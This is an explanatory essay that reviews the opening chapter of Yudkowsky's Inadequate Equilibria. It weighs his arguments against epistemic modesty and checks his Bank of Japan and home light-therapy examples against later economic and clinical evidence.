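# "Inadequacy and Modesty": Yudkowsky's case for sometimes outguessing experts

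## What does Yudkowsky claim, and when does the theory expect experts to fail?

"Inadequacy and Modesty" is the first chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when a person may reasonably think they know better than experts or established institutions. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who writes about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley, California, nonprofit he helped found, published the book, and the full text is free online. The book's question, in his words, is "When should I think that I may be able to do something unusually well?" It comes up when a patient reads bloggers praising a diet their doctor has never mentioned, or when a would-be founder wonders why nobody has already built the product they have in mind.

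Yudkowsky contrasts two approaches that he considers incompatible. Modest epistemology, or modesty, is the view that you should give your own reasoning little or no extra weight when others, especially experts, disagree. It usually implies that you can't expect to succeed at something people don't usually do, since you may be deluding yourself that you're better than they are. The software developer Hal Finney held a strong version. On most issues he adopted the majority view by default and departed from it only for good and convincing reasons. Yudkowsky's own approach, inadequacy analysis, uses incentives to predict where a society will fail to take good opportunities. It involves asking who would gain from correcting a mistake and whether they have the power to do so.

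Much of the dispute depends on a distinction from forecasting research between an inside view, which is a judgment based on the particulars of the case, and an outside view, which is based on how similar people or cases usually turn out. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) gives an example. Alexander's father used to leave time-share presentations sure that he had found a wonderful purchase, because the salespeople had explained why this one had no hidden problems. The family would remind him that everybody who bought a time-share regretted it. He still found the pitch convincing, but he accepted that he was one more person impressed by a time-share pitch, and he didn't buy.

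Yudkowsky grants that the outside view often wins. He cites an experiment on Christmas shopping by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross. People who described their plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before the holiday, and people who only named a date expected to finish four days before it. Both groups finished about three days before. He thinks the outside view breaks down where causes differ from case to case, because each side in an argument can then choose the comparison group that suits it. The first moon rocket's course, for example, could not have been plotted from the record of earlier moon rockets, because there were none. *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, objects that Yudkowsky treats the inside and outside views as rivals, whereas the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock advises people to balance them and to look for comparison cases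 even when an event looks unique. That seems right as forecasting advice, and inadequacy analysis can incorporate it, since estimating how often institutions with a given set of incentives go wrong is itself a use of the outside view.

The opening chapter introduces the contrast through Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan and the 130 light bulbs he hung up to treat his wife's winter depression. He presents the theory in chapter 2, "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy", where he defines efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy. He then lists the causes of institutional failure, discusses how to use the theory in everyday life, and attacks modesty directly in the later chapters.

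### Efficiency

An old joke illustrates the idea. Two economists are walking down a street when one spots a $20 bill on the ground. The other says it can't be real, or somebody would have picked it up already. On an ordinary street the second economist is being silly, because people do find $20 bills there. When Yudkowsky asked a group of twenty young people, five had found one on the street. But if a bill has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York, it is probably fake or glued to the floor, because thousands of people have walked past it with good reason to pick it up.

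His best real example of Grand Central is the pricing of shares in S&P 500 companies, roughly the 500 largest American firms on the stock market, relative to one another over the next three months. Financial firms offer physics PhDs millions of dollars to work on those prices, and far more if they outperform. Traders learn quickly and repeatedly whether they were right. Thousands of them can enter the market, and no central authority can veto a correction. Anyone who spots a systematic error of 1% stands to make a billion dollars, and their trades push the price toward the right value. If any of these conditions is missing, there is less reason to trust the price.

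A price is efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict whether it will rise or fall on average. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. It is more likely to rise than fall, but the expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0, so a buyer gains nothing on average. Efficiency is relative to you because a company insider with unpublished news may be able to predict what an outsider cannot. An efficient price need not be fair, and it can still jump on news that nobody could have foreseen. Financial economists would add an allowance for risk, since shares tend to rise over the long run as compensation for the risk of holding them. Yudkowsky avoids most of that complication by considering relative prices over a few months.

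Where these conditions hold, Yudkowsky defers as much as anyone. He says he cannot predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months, and that an uncle who tripled his money on one stock was lucky.

### Inexploitability

Many prices fail this test without giving the people who notice a way to profit. The photo-sharing startup Color Labs raised $41 million from investors, and almost everyone on the online forum Hacker News predicted that it would flop. It did, and the team sold itself to Apple for $7 million. The people who predicted the failure could not make money from it because they had no way to short-sell the startup's shares. Short-selling means borrowing an asset, selling it, and buying it back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. Short sales also lower an inflated price by adding to the supply. Yudkowsky calls a market like the one for Color's shares inexploitable,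 meaning that nobody can knowingly get much more of some resource, such as money, than their competitors, even if prices are wrong.

The housing market has the same gap, which Yudkowsky illustrates with an imaginary town called Boomville. Of its 100,000 houses, 10,000 come up for sale. Twenty thousand fools believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect the local shale-oil business to collapse and house prices to fall with it. The managers can decline to buy, but they cannot borrow a particular house and sell it to one of the fools. So the fools bid against one another until half of them give up, and the price settles at whatever the rest will pay. If a seller listed a house far below its future value, however, any of the managers could buy it, and the bargain would be gone. Boomville therefore has many overpriced houses and hardly any underpriced ones. An ordinary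 buyer there can reasonably suspect that a house is overpriced, but shouldn't expect to make a large profit by buying one.

During the 2016 US presidential election, Hillary Clinton's price differed between two prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. At one point Clinton traded at 60 cents on PredictIt, the market legally open to Americans, and at 80 cents on Betfair, a larger international exchange. Someone free to use both could have bought Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump for 20 cents on Betfair. Together the two contracts would have cost 80 cents and paid $1 whichever candidate won, a near-certain return of 25%.

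Nobody could collect that return on a useful scale. US rules kept Americans off Betfair. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, took 10% of profits and charged 5% on withdrawals, and Yudkowsky would have owed another 37.3% of any gain in federal and state income tax. He looked into simply buying Clinton contracts on PredictIt and concluded that he could expect little more than $30 for his trouble. The sum is easy to reconstruct:

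- The maximum stake of $850 buys about 1,417 contracts, which pay $1,417 if Clinton wins, a profit of $567.
- The profit fee takes $57, the withdrawal fee $68 and income tax about $190, which leaves roughly $1,102.
- At Betfair's odds that happens four times in five, so the bet is worth about $881 on average, or $31 more than it costs.

Clinton lost, so the actual bet would have cost him the whole $850.

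Yudkowsky argues that without the fees and limits, the two prices would have been the same, leaving no free money to collect. Later evidence supports this mechanism, though not quite the claim of exact equality. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that PredictIt's traders in 2016 leaned toward their own party, with registered Democrats placing 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%. They attribute this to the $850 cap, which they say stopped profit-seeking traders from staking enough to set the price. In the 2024 presidential race, four betting markets without such a cap, including the American exchange Kalshi, forecast the national result about equally well, and all of them did better than PredictIt, which still had its limit.

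Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, matched contracts across ten platforms and found that the prices of equivalent ones still differed by 2–4% on average, even in busy markets. They attribute the gaps to friction rather than disagreement about the events. A trader who buys opposite sides on two platforms cannot cancel one position against the other, and must leave money in both until the event is over. Because correcting a price always costs something, errors smaller than that cost can last.

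### Adequacy

Much of what people want from experts, such as cures or sound policy, has no market price, so Yudkowsky uses a different standard, adequacy. A system is adequate at a given rate of conversion, such as lives saved per dollar, if people have already taken the obvious opportunities at that rate. For instance, a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no obvious way of doing so remains unused.

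Yudkowsky uses a toy model of academic research to show how a field full of hard-working people can fall short. Every project in the model needs both a researcher and a grantmaker. The researchers want citations, and one of them will take on any visible project that promises at least two citations per day of work, such as 80 citations for 40 days. Suppose first that the grantmakers are altruists who will fund anything that yields a quality-adjusted life-year (a QALY, roughly one year of healthy life) for $100. A project yielding 1,000 QALYs per dollar could still be neglected if it earned too few citations. But a single researcher who cares more about QALYs than about citations can take it on, because funding is available. Another such researcher will take the next best project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and the field improves with each one who joins.

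Now suppose grantmakers want prestige instead. Yudkowsky jokingly measures it in units of Stephen Hawking, because somebody will always pay $50,000 to see their name next to his in the newspapers. A project that would yield 100 QALYs per dollar, but few citations and no glamour, then goes undone. An altruistic researcher can't find anyone to fund it, and an altruistic grantmaker can't find a qualified researcher to do it. One person in the right place can fix a system with one broken part, but not a system with two. Two altruists who happened to meet could do the project together, so the result depends on such people being rare and hard to match. Yudkowsky admits that the argument may be incomplete, since academia matches researchers with funders far less smoothly than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers.

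Yudkowsky distinguishes inexploitability from inadequacy by their units. A system is inexploitable in a single unit, such as dollars, when none of the strategies you can competently carry out will knowably get you much more of it than other people are getting. A system is inadequate in a ratio of two units, such as QALYs per dollar or effective treatments per hour of research, when people in it could convert one into the other at a better rate and many of them would like to, but something blocks them. The academics in the toy model compete so hard for citations and grant money that they leave no easy gains in either for a newcomer, but they are dreadful at turning grant money into health.

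### How systems get stuck

Free energy is Yudkowsky's term for gains that competing agents want and could seize, and which therefore rarely stay available. An efficient market contains none. Yudkowsky argues that a terrible institution usually contains none either, because the people inside it are already competing as hard as they can for journal space, grants and reputation. If doing the institution's official job well earned those rewards, they would already be doing it well. People commit what he calls the Free Energy Fallacy when they see the job done badly and conclude that they can take over by doing it better. They overlook that insiders have no time or money to spare for an outsider who does better work.

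In the chapter "Moloch's Toolbox", Yudkowsky groups the causes of failure into three kinds. In the first, the people who decide gain nothing from being right. In the second, the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people who need it, because they can't tell an honest expert from everyone else demanding their attention, much as a used-car buyer learns little from a seller's assurance that the car is sound. In the third, everybody is stuck in a bad equilibrium. Each person is making their best move given what the others are doing, so nobody gains by leaving alone, even though all would be better off leaving together. Alexander's example is a small rival to Uber. With only twenty drivers, passengers may wait an hour for a car, so they don't switch, and without passengers the drivers get bored and give up.

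Yudkowsky's main example combines all of these. Some newborns with damaged digestive tracts need feeding through a vein, and for decades the standard American formula took its fat from soybean oil. In the comparison he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, as did 4 of 42 whom doctors had switched to fish oil. As of 2016, American doctors could use the fish-oil version only with a special permit, for babies who already had liver damage. Researchers had little reason to run the large study that might have settled the matter, because journals and universities reward discoveries over confirmations. The few people who understood the chemistry could not get enough attention because so many other causes were competing for it. And a journal that changed its standards alone would have lost its best papers to competitors.

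Economists will find most of this familiar. Robin Hanson, an economist who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, notes in *Why Be Contrarian?* that his profession already speaks of "agency costs" and "market failures". In his milder example, drivers with a map or a GPS can often find better routes than the official road signs give, because the officials who place the signs like to placate residents who want less traffic.

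### Knowing better without profiting

You can often know better than an institution even when you can't profit from it. Before trying to outdo one, it helps to find out what its people are competing for. If you want the same thing, getting it is likely to be as hard for you as it is for them. If you want something that few of them are pursuing, such as the health of one particular person, you may be able to do better than they have. Yudkowsky could therefore think he was right about the Bank of Japan without expecting to make money from it, and try his light bulbs at home without expecting to build a reputation in medicine.

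Yudkowsky suggests that most people will substantially improve on their civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and only after years of work. About once a year, they might combine ideas that dissenting experts already hold into a solution for their own use that beats the standard one. Far more often, they will pick a side in an existing dispute between experts, which he considers much easier than contributing something new. Hanson accepts the yearly personal successes but objects to the claim about picking sides. He argues that broken incentives can explain why official advice is poor without giving readers any reason to think they can tell which of the disagreeing experts is right.

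Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who admired the book, has a different doubt. In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asks whether equilibria explain more than a small minority of the failures people run into. He estimates that in about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, the problem was an "empty skull", meaning one person who could have solved it without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If that is typical, many bad systems are easier to fix than Yudkowsky thinks, because overruling one person would be enough. Douglas Knight, in a comment under Aaronson's review, answered that the book is mainly about systems that produce knowledge, not about offices that process requests. One stubborn official at a research funder can't hold back a whole field, because scientists can apply elsewhere. Knight's reply is fair for science but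 weaker for a regulator with no competitor.

Yudkowsky's scheme also includes the empty skull, as a decision-maker who gains nothing from being right. But this explains only how such a person keeps the job. Aaronson was fairly sure that he and his colleagues would have behaved better in the same position, and a theory built on incentives does little to explain why one official obstructs and another helps. Aaronson's two-thirds figure is one man's recollection, so it doesn't establish how common such people are.

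Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can invent an inadequacy story about almost anything. The financial system has many faults, but listing them will not help anyone double their money on S&P 500 shares. A story about what is wrong with a system therefore has to be tested against observations that could disprove it. For example, when it was illegal to sell the fish-oil formula across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to get it from the one hospital in Boston that had it. This is evidence against the cynical explanation that the soybean-oil deaths happened because parents don't care much about newborns. Yudkowsky has made this kind of mistake himself. After reading attacks on string theory, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle they had predicted, and lost when it turned up in the last tenth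 of the range they had left to search.

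## Did the Bank of Japan and light-therapy examples hold up?

Yudkowsky opens the book with a case in which events seemed to prove him right. For an earlier paper, he needed the growth rate of a country that could no longer get richer by importing well-tested innovations. Japan was an obvious candidate, but he left it out because he considered its monetary policy "utterly deranged". He believed that the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, was creating too little money and costing Japan "trillions of dollars of real economic growth".

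A friend whom Yudkowsky calls John read the draft and asked how he could know this. John said that Japan's slump might have come from its aging and shrinking population, the low share of women in work, or heavy regulation, and that macroeconomists have little data and a poor record of prediction. He had also caught Yudkowsky in confident mistakes before. Yudkowsky had endorsed the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, and had lost money to John by betting that AI would improve more slowly than it did.

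Yudkowsky answered that he had taken the criticism from economics bloggers rather than working it out himself. One was Scott Sumner, an economist who wants central banks to aim for steady growth in total spending. Some of these bloggers had made predictions that came true, and their reasoning made sense to him. He also saw no strong reason to expect the Bank to be right. One committee controlled Japan's money supply, and its members would earn no bonus if the economy grew by a trillion dollars. Outsiders who saw the error couldn't overrule the committee, and they couldn't profit from the error because share prices already reflected the weak growth investors expected. An error could therefore last for years, even with enormous sums at stake.

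The Bank of Japan changed its policy less than a month after the exchange with John. Shinzo Abe had made monetary policy part of his campaign for prime minister. Under pressure from him, the Bank's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out in 2013 to double the money supply by buying government bonds with newly created electronic money. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3%, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP". He took this as proof that the economy had been running far below capacity for lack of money.

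Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked that claim against official figures. Apart from the recession of 2008–09, Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Inflation stayed below the Bank's 2% target until 2022, except for a brief jump in April 2014 that Barnett attributed to a rise in sales tax. The article that Yudkowsky cites as an update doesn't report real GDP and relies mainly on employment, where Barnett found the effect weak.

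Himino (2025), a deputy governor of the Bank, supported Barnett on the trend in the speech *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, saying that real GDP had grown steadily since 2004 apart from temporary falls in the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. Yudkowsky's before-and-after comparison is therefore wrong. The old policy may still have been a mistake, and Barnett, who broadly shares Sumner's views on monetary policy, doesn't claim that the Bank was wrong to print more money.

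### Was the policy too tight?

It probably was. In an interview with the Japan Economic Foundation, Kuroda said that consumer prices fell by an average of 0.3% a year from 1998 to 2012. Falling prices make borrowing more expensive in real terms. A company that borrows at 0% while prices fall by 1% must repay money worth more than what it borrowed. A central bank would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but Japan's were already about zero.

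In December 2024 the Bank published its *Review of Monetary Policy from a Broad Perspective*, which covers the quarter-century since the late 1990s. In a summary for the government, Governor Kazuo Ueda (2024) wrote that the large-scale easing had raised output and prices and that its overall effect so far had been positive. But the effect was smaller than the Bank had first expected, he added, partly because people's expectations about prices proved hard to change. He also wrote that the easing had made the government bond market work less well and that some harmful effects might still emerge.

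John's alternatives also have some merit. Himino's account of the Review lists causes of the long stagnation that more money would not obviously have cured, including debts left by the property and share bubble that burst in the early 1990s, a banking crisis, and competition from abroad. A commenter under Yudkowsky's chapter pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, not far behind 2.0% in the United States. The commenter also thought the governors had some reason for caution, since Japan had lost control of inflation in the early 1970s.

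The way the policy changed doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's explanation of why it had lasted. Nothing in his account suggests that Kuroda stood to gain more from economic growth than earlier governors had. Instead, an elected government had made the policy a campaign issue and got a governor who shared its view. The lack of bonuses may explain why the committee was slow to correct itself, but political pressure and the choice of governor evidently mattered too. Yudkowsky says that the Bank had resisted such pressure before, and that being confident about the whole situation would require a much larger model of it.

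### Was the loss trillions of dollars?

Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted, thinks the new policy raised Japan's real output, but in reply to Barnett's critique he said that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He thinks monetary stimulus can't raise output permanently, because wages and prices eventually adjust, but he saw substantial evidence of a temporary gain. Share prices rose as if investors expected faster growth, and unemployment fell well below its level in the mild boom of 2006. Growth also held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after a similar one in the 1990s, even though the working-age population was growing more slowly.

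Economists at the Bank have since estimated the size of the gain in *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing* (Haba, Izawa and colleagues, 2025). They estimated what interest rates and inflation expectations would have been without the policy, fed these into a model of the Japanese economy, and compared the result with actual events. They estimated that from 2013 to mid-2023, the policy raised the level of real GDP by 1.3–1.8% on average and annual inflation by 0.5–0.7 percentage points.

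We can roughly convert these figures into dollars using Japan's 2013 GDP, about $5 trillion, throughout for simplicity.

- A gain of 1.3–1.8% is worth $65–90 billion a year, or about $670–920 billion over the ten and a quarter years in the study.
- If the same policy would have helped as much from 1998 to 2012, its absence cost about $1.0–1.35 trillion over those fifteen years.
- For the loss to reach $2 trillion in that time, the policy would have had to raise GDP by about 2.7%, which is half as much again as the top of the Bank's range.

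Yudkowsky could answer that the loss should be measured against a policy strong enough to reach the 2% target. Raising inflation from −0.3% to 2% would have taken an increase of 2.3 points, roughly four times what Haba and colleagues attribute to the actual policy. If output had risen in proportion, GDP would have been about 6% higher, or $300 billion a year, and the loss would have passed $2 trillion in seven years. But this assumes the economy had that much spare capacity year after year. Unemployment never went above 5.6% even in recessions, though Ueda's summary describes women and older people as a reserve of labor that took years to draw into work. A loss of "trillions" is therefore possible, but only in comparison with a stronger policy whose effects nobody has observed. A total of around $1 trillion is easier to defend, because it rests on evidence from the policy Japan actually tried.

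Even that figure is uncertain. The Japan Times (2024) noted in its report on the staff research that the Bank's studies have generally favored its own past policies. *Survey of the Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy*, by the academic economists Aoki and Ueda (2025), found that most published studies report positive effects but disagree widely about their size. For bond purchases equal to a 10% rise in the balances that commercial banks keep at the Bank of Japan, estimates of the effect on output range from statistically undetectable to an increase of about 3%. The effect is hard to isolate because central banks respond to the economy, so their actions change along with everything else. In July 2012, for example, the head of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The yen later stopped rising and share prices recovered around the world, so a study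 that leaves out the promise may credit Kuroda with too much of the recovery.

### Did 2013 test the claim?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that Japan never fully tried the policy he favored. Sumner's approach requires creating enough money to raise total spending and inflation, but inflation hardly rose. If they are right, the prediction remains untested, and Yudkowsky was wrong to announce a result.

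The size of the easing counts against that defense. By 2019, it had enlarged the Bank of Japan's balance sheet by about 100% of GDP, compared with roughly 20% in the United States and 40% in the euro area, according to Aoki and Ueda. If too little money had been costing Japan trillions, even a partial correction on this scale should have produced a large improvement. Between 2013 and 2017, total spending before adjusting for inflation grew by about 2% a year and real GDP by about 1%.

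Shioji (2026), a macroeconomist and one of eight scholars who contributed comments to the Review, explains in *Reflecting on Japan's "Transcendental" Monetary Policy* why creating so much money had so little effect. When the Bank buys a bond from a commercial bank, it pays by crediting the account that the commercial bank holds with it. That account earns almost no interest, so the commercial bank would normally lend the money out. But with interest rates at zero, lending earned very little too, and most of the new money stayed in the accounts. The Bank missed its promised target of 2% inflation within two years. Shioji thinks the policy worked best much later, in the 2020s, when prices were rising worldwide and the Bank surprised people by continuing to ease.

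Printing money on an enormous scale did not by itself bring steady inflation, so Yudkowsky's diagnosis looks less simple than he made it sound. The policy may still have prevented something worse. In the Bank's staff model, prices would have fallen until around 2022 without it. Even if Yudkowsky had reported the earlier trend correctly, the 2013 figures would have been weak evidence, because one country's growth in one year isn't enough to separate the effect of new money from that of the world recovery or of government spending, which Abe also increased.

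Yudkowsky also used real growth as his measure, which suited Sumner's theory badly. Sumner's approach aims to stabilize the growth of total spending, so the most direct sign of success would have been a rise in that growth rate. Real growth also depends on productivity and population. Yudkowsky seems to have followed a sensible economist but misjudged what would count as evidence that he was right.

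### Did Yudkowsky outguess the experts or choose among them?

On the Bank of Japan, Yudkowsky was choosing among experts. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, had written papers on what the bank was doing wrong. Nobel laureates had criticized it, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should print more money. Yudkowsky learned some of this only while writing the chapter. He calls the example cherry-picked and grants that, to a modest reader, it looks like ordinary dissent among mainstream experts. But he thinks it still supports his view of institutions, because the central bank of a rich democracy kept a policy that contradicted accepted theory and was opposed by prominent economists and the country's own government.

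One commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter replied that a modest reasoner would have reached the same conclusion. If you have some reason to doubt the Bank's authority, and economists with a good record of prediction say it is wrong, you can side with them without understanding their argument. The commenter said he would have done so himself. To tell the two approaches apart, you'd need a case in which Yudkowsky relied on his own knowledge of economics, with no authority to follow, and turned out to be right.

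Another commenter defended the example, reading Yudkowsky as saying that a central bank's word should carry little weight to begin with, so an ordinary amount of argument can be enough to conclude that the bank is mistaken. You don't need to know which error its governors made or why. This differs from modesty, but the Japanese case can't show which view is right, because Yudkowsky had both the argument and the economists' records, and both supported the same conclusion.

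Yudkowsky's claim that picking sides is much easier than original work seems right, since a reader can check whose past predictions came true without being able to build a model of the Japanese economy. But Hanson's doubt that readers can pick reliably still stands. Yudkowsky himself appears to have picked a good side on Japan, but he admits he picked a bad one on obesity. An author choosing an example will naturally remember a success, so measuring Yudkowsky's skill would require a list, made before anyone knew the answers, of every dispute in which he took a side.

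Sumner himself doesn't think that someone in power should act on a personal theory. Gregory Lewis, a defender of modesty, quotes him as saying that a dictator should follow the consensus. This is consistent with arguing publicly that the consensus is wrong, because other economists can ignore a mistaken blog post, whereas a dictator's mistake becomes policy for a whole country. But a reader who trusts Sumner's judgment has reason to accept both his criticism of the Bank of Japan and his warning against acting on such criticisms alone.

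### The light bulbs

Yudkowsky's other opening example concerns his wife, Brienne, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried sitting in front of a lightbox for an hour a day without success, but a trip to Chile, where it was summer, had helped. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the sun worked and a small lamp didn't, the next step was to try more light. For about $600 he put 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, each equivalent to a 60-watt bulb. Some of the bedroom lights came on at 7:30 in the morning, before she woke.

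Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. The next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights, they improved only partly, but she didn't have the suicidal thoughts she'd had in the years before the treatment. Yudkowsky had found no published study of the idea. He didn't take this as a sign that it was bad, because he doubted that medical researchers had tested even the first idea he thought of. He said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people, since most treatments for depression don't, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that had resisted other treatment.

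Researchers had studied something close to Yudkowsky's idea. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life with Bright Light* (2011) describes brightly lit treatment rooms in Sweden, which grew out of rooms the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm had built for hormone research. Patients had to travel to these rooms, though, while Yudkowsky wanted to light a home for much of the day.

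*The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, a review of treatments for depression, describes a later randomized trial of home lighting. In the trial, 62 people received either bright whole-room light at home for six hours a day or a standard 10,000-lux lightbox for 30 minutes a day. (Lux measures how much light falls on a surface.) Symptoms improved similarly in both groups.

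This moderately supports the bulbs, since they did about as well as an accepted treatment, but it doesn't suggest that they work better. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile difference. With 31 people in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a comparison of two active treatments. It also had no group receiving dim light, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the light.

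That last gap matters because many people with winter depression improve on a treatment that shouldn't do much. *BioClock* (2025), the plan for a new trial of light therapy, describes an earlier trial with 96 patients. After three weeks, 61% of patients given bright light were free of the disorder, but so were 32% of those given dim light. Expectation, researchers' attention and the natural course of the illness can all contribute to such improvement, and any of them could have helped Brienne.

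A brighter house also may not give the eye more light than a lightbox does, although Yudkowsky assumed it would. A 60-watt-equivalent bulb typically gives off about 800 lumens, so 65 of them produce 52,000. Spread over a room of 20 square meters, that comes to about 2,600 lux, roughly a quarter of what a 10,000-lux box delivers to someone sitting close to it. But people can spend longer in the lit room, and six hours at 2,600 lux adds up to about three times as much light as half an hour at 10,000.

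Researchers also disagree about whether more light is always better. *BioClock* reports greater benefits at higher intensities. But *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light* (Meesters, Dekker and colleagues, 2011), a randomized trial, found that a much dimmer light with extra blue in it worked as well as 10,000 lux. Color may therefore matter as well as brightness. Timing may matter too, since some studies find a clear benefit only from morning light. Brienne's early bedroom lights changed both the timing and the amount of light, so her recovery can't show which change helped.

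Brienne's experience is still better evidence than a single good month would be. She had already tried a lightbox without success, improved under the bulbs in two winters, and did less well in the winter when she used fewer of them. But nobody assigned the lighting at random, she knew when she was receiving it, and depression varies from year to year without any treatment. Switching between bright and ordinary lighting in a random order over several winters would have been more informative, though few people would risk a severe depression to do that. The most useful trial for other patients would recruit people for whom a lightbox had already failed.

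Yudkowsky didn't need strong evidence to justify buying the bulbs. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, they would have cost $6,000 per person helped, and the couple were already considering winters in South America. A modest person could have made the same bet, because no expert had said the bulbs wouldn't work. Doctors' silence about an idea is much weaker evidence against it than their considered rejection, and trying something cheap at home doesn't require believing you know more about depression than they do.

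## Is it a mistake to defer to others by default?

Yudkowsky's two opening examples are compatible with modesty, so they can't show whether modesty is a mistake. He argues against it mainly through a set of general arguments in chapter 6 of the book. These are easier to judge alongside the best case for deferring, which relies on simple mathematics about combining opinions.

### The case for modesty

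In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, Hal Finney pictures everyone's opinions on a question as a bell curve, with the truth somewhere to one side of the peak. You do better to keep your own opinion only if it is closer to the truth than the average is. Only a minority are ever in that position, because everyone on the other side of the average from the truth would do better to switch to the average, and so would anyone who overshoots the truth by more than the average falls short. This minority is about 8% of people if the average is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), and about 48% if it is wrong by a whole one. The argument assumes that you don't know where you are on the curve. Finney thinks you should distrust any feeling that you do, because overconfidence makes your own opinion look better justified than it is.

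In the October 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis argues that on virtually every question, your own conviction should count no more than that of one epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. Suppose two peers, Adam and Beatrice, argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still puts the probability that it is at 0.8, and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. A bystander who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favor either, so he should settle on 0.6.

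A common way to score forecasts shows why. Each forecast is penalized by the square of its distance from the truth, with an oak counted as 1 and anything else as 0. If the tree is an oak, the bystander's penalty is 0.16, while Adam's and Beatrice's average 0.20. If it isn't, the figures are 0.36 and 0.40. Either way, his penalty is lower than he could expect from picking one of their forecasts at random. Adam and Beatrice know as much as he does about their relative reliability, so they should move to 0.6 as well.

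Adam's 0.8 already reflects everything he made of the leaf shapes, so moving to 0.6 doesn't waste what he knows about them. If he then raised the number again because the leaves still looked convincing, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

The benefit of averaging guesses grows with the size of the group. Suppose n people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their errors are independent and unbiased, so overestimates tend to cancel underestimates. The sum of their errors has n times the variance of a single error. Averaging divides that sum by n, which divides its variance by n² and leaves 1/n of the variance of a single error. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by a factor of √n, which is about 3 for ten people and 10 for a hundred. If instead every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because everyone read the same newspaper, the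 typical error of the average never falls below half that of one person, however large the group.

Lewis gives more weight to better judges. He compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds almost nothing once you have read the clock. His practical rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and hold no confident view if they don't.

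He asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that a field has a poor record of prediction isn't enough, because yours may be no better and you probably know less. Political bias among economists is a reason to trust your own judgment over theirs only if you are less prone to it. His example is a student who learns in an introductory class that a minimum wage must reduce employment, since firms won't keep workers who produce less than they are paid. When 38 American economic experts were polled on whether this happens, they were fairly evenly split. All of them know the classroom argument, so they presumably know other things that complicate it.

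The same question challenges inadequacy analysis. Lewis accepts that bad incentives make experts less accurate, but he doubts that experts often end up less accurate than outsiders as a result. For example, a drug company wants evidence for its drug whether or not the drug works, but that evidence is easier to get if it does. He does allow for gaps in expertise. Public health specialists know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine on its own, so an outsider can catch up with them faster on nicotine.

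### When averaging fails

Splitting the difference works for Adam and Beatrice because they share the same evidence. The philosopher M. A. Weber writes that the standard interpretation of giving peers equal weight is taking the plain average of everyone's credences. Averaging can give a badly wrong answer when people have separate evidence. Suppose two peers start at 0.5, and each reaches 0.7 after seeing evidence the other hasn't. The average is 0.7, but Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a higher figure.

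- A credence of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. Both people started at even odds, so each one's evidence favors the claim by 7 to 3.
- Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so together they favor it by 49 to 9.
- Odds of 49 to 9 are a probability of 49/58, or about 0.84.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a family of rules that work this way. Under these rules, two people can end up more confident together than either was alone, which the paper calls synergy. But multiplying odds doesn't always work. If two people each give a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six, neither has learned anything from the other, so their odds should stay at 1 to 5. Multiplying them would wrongly give odds of 1 to 25.

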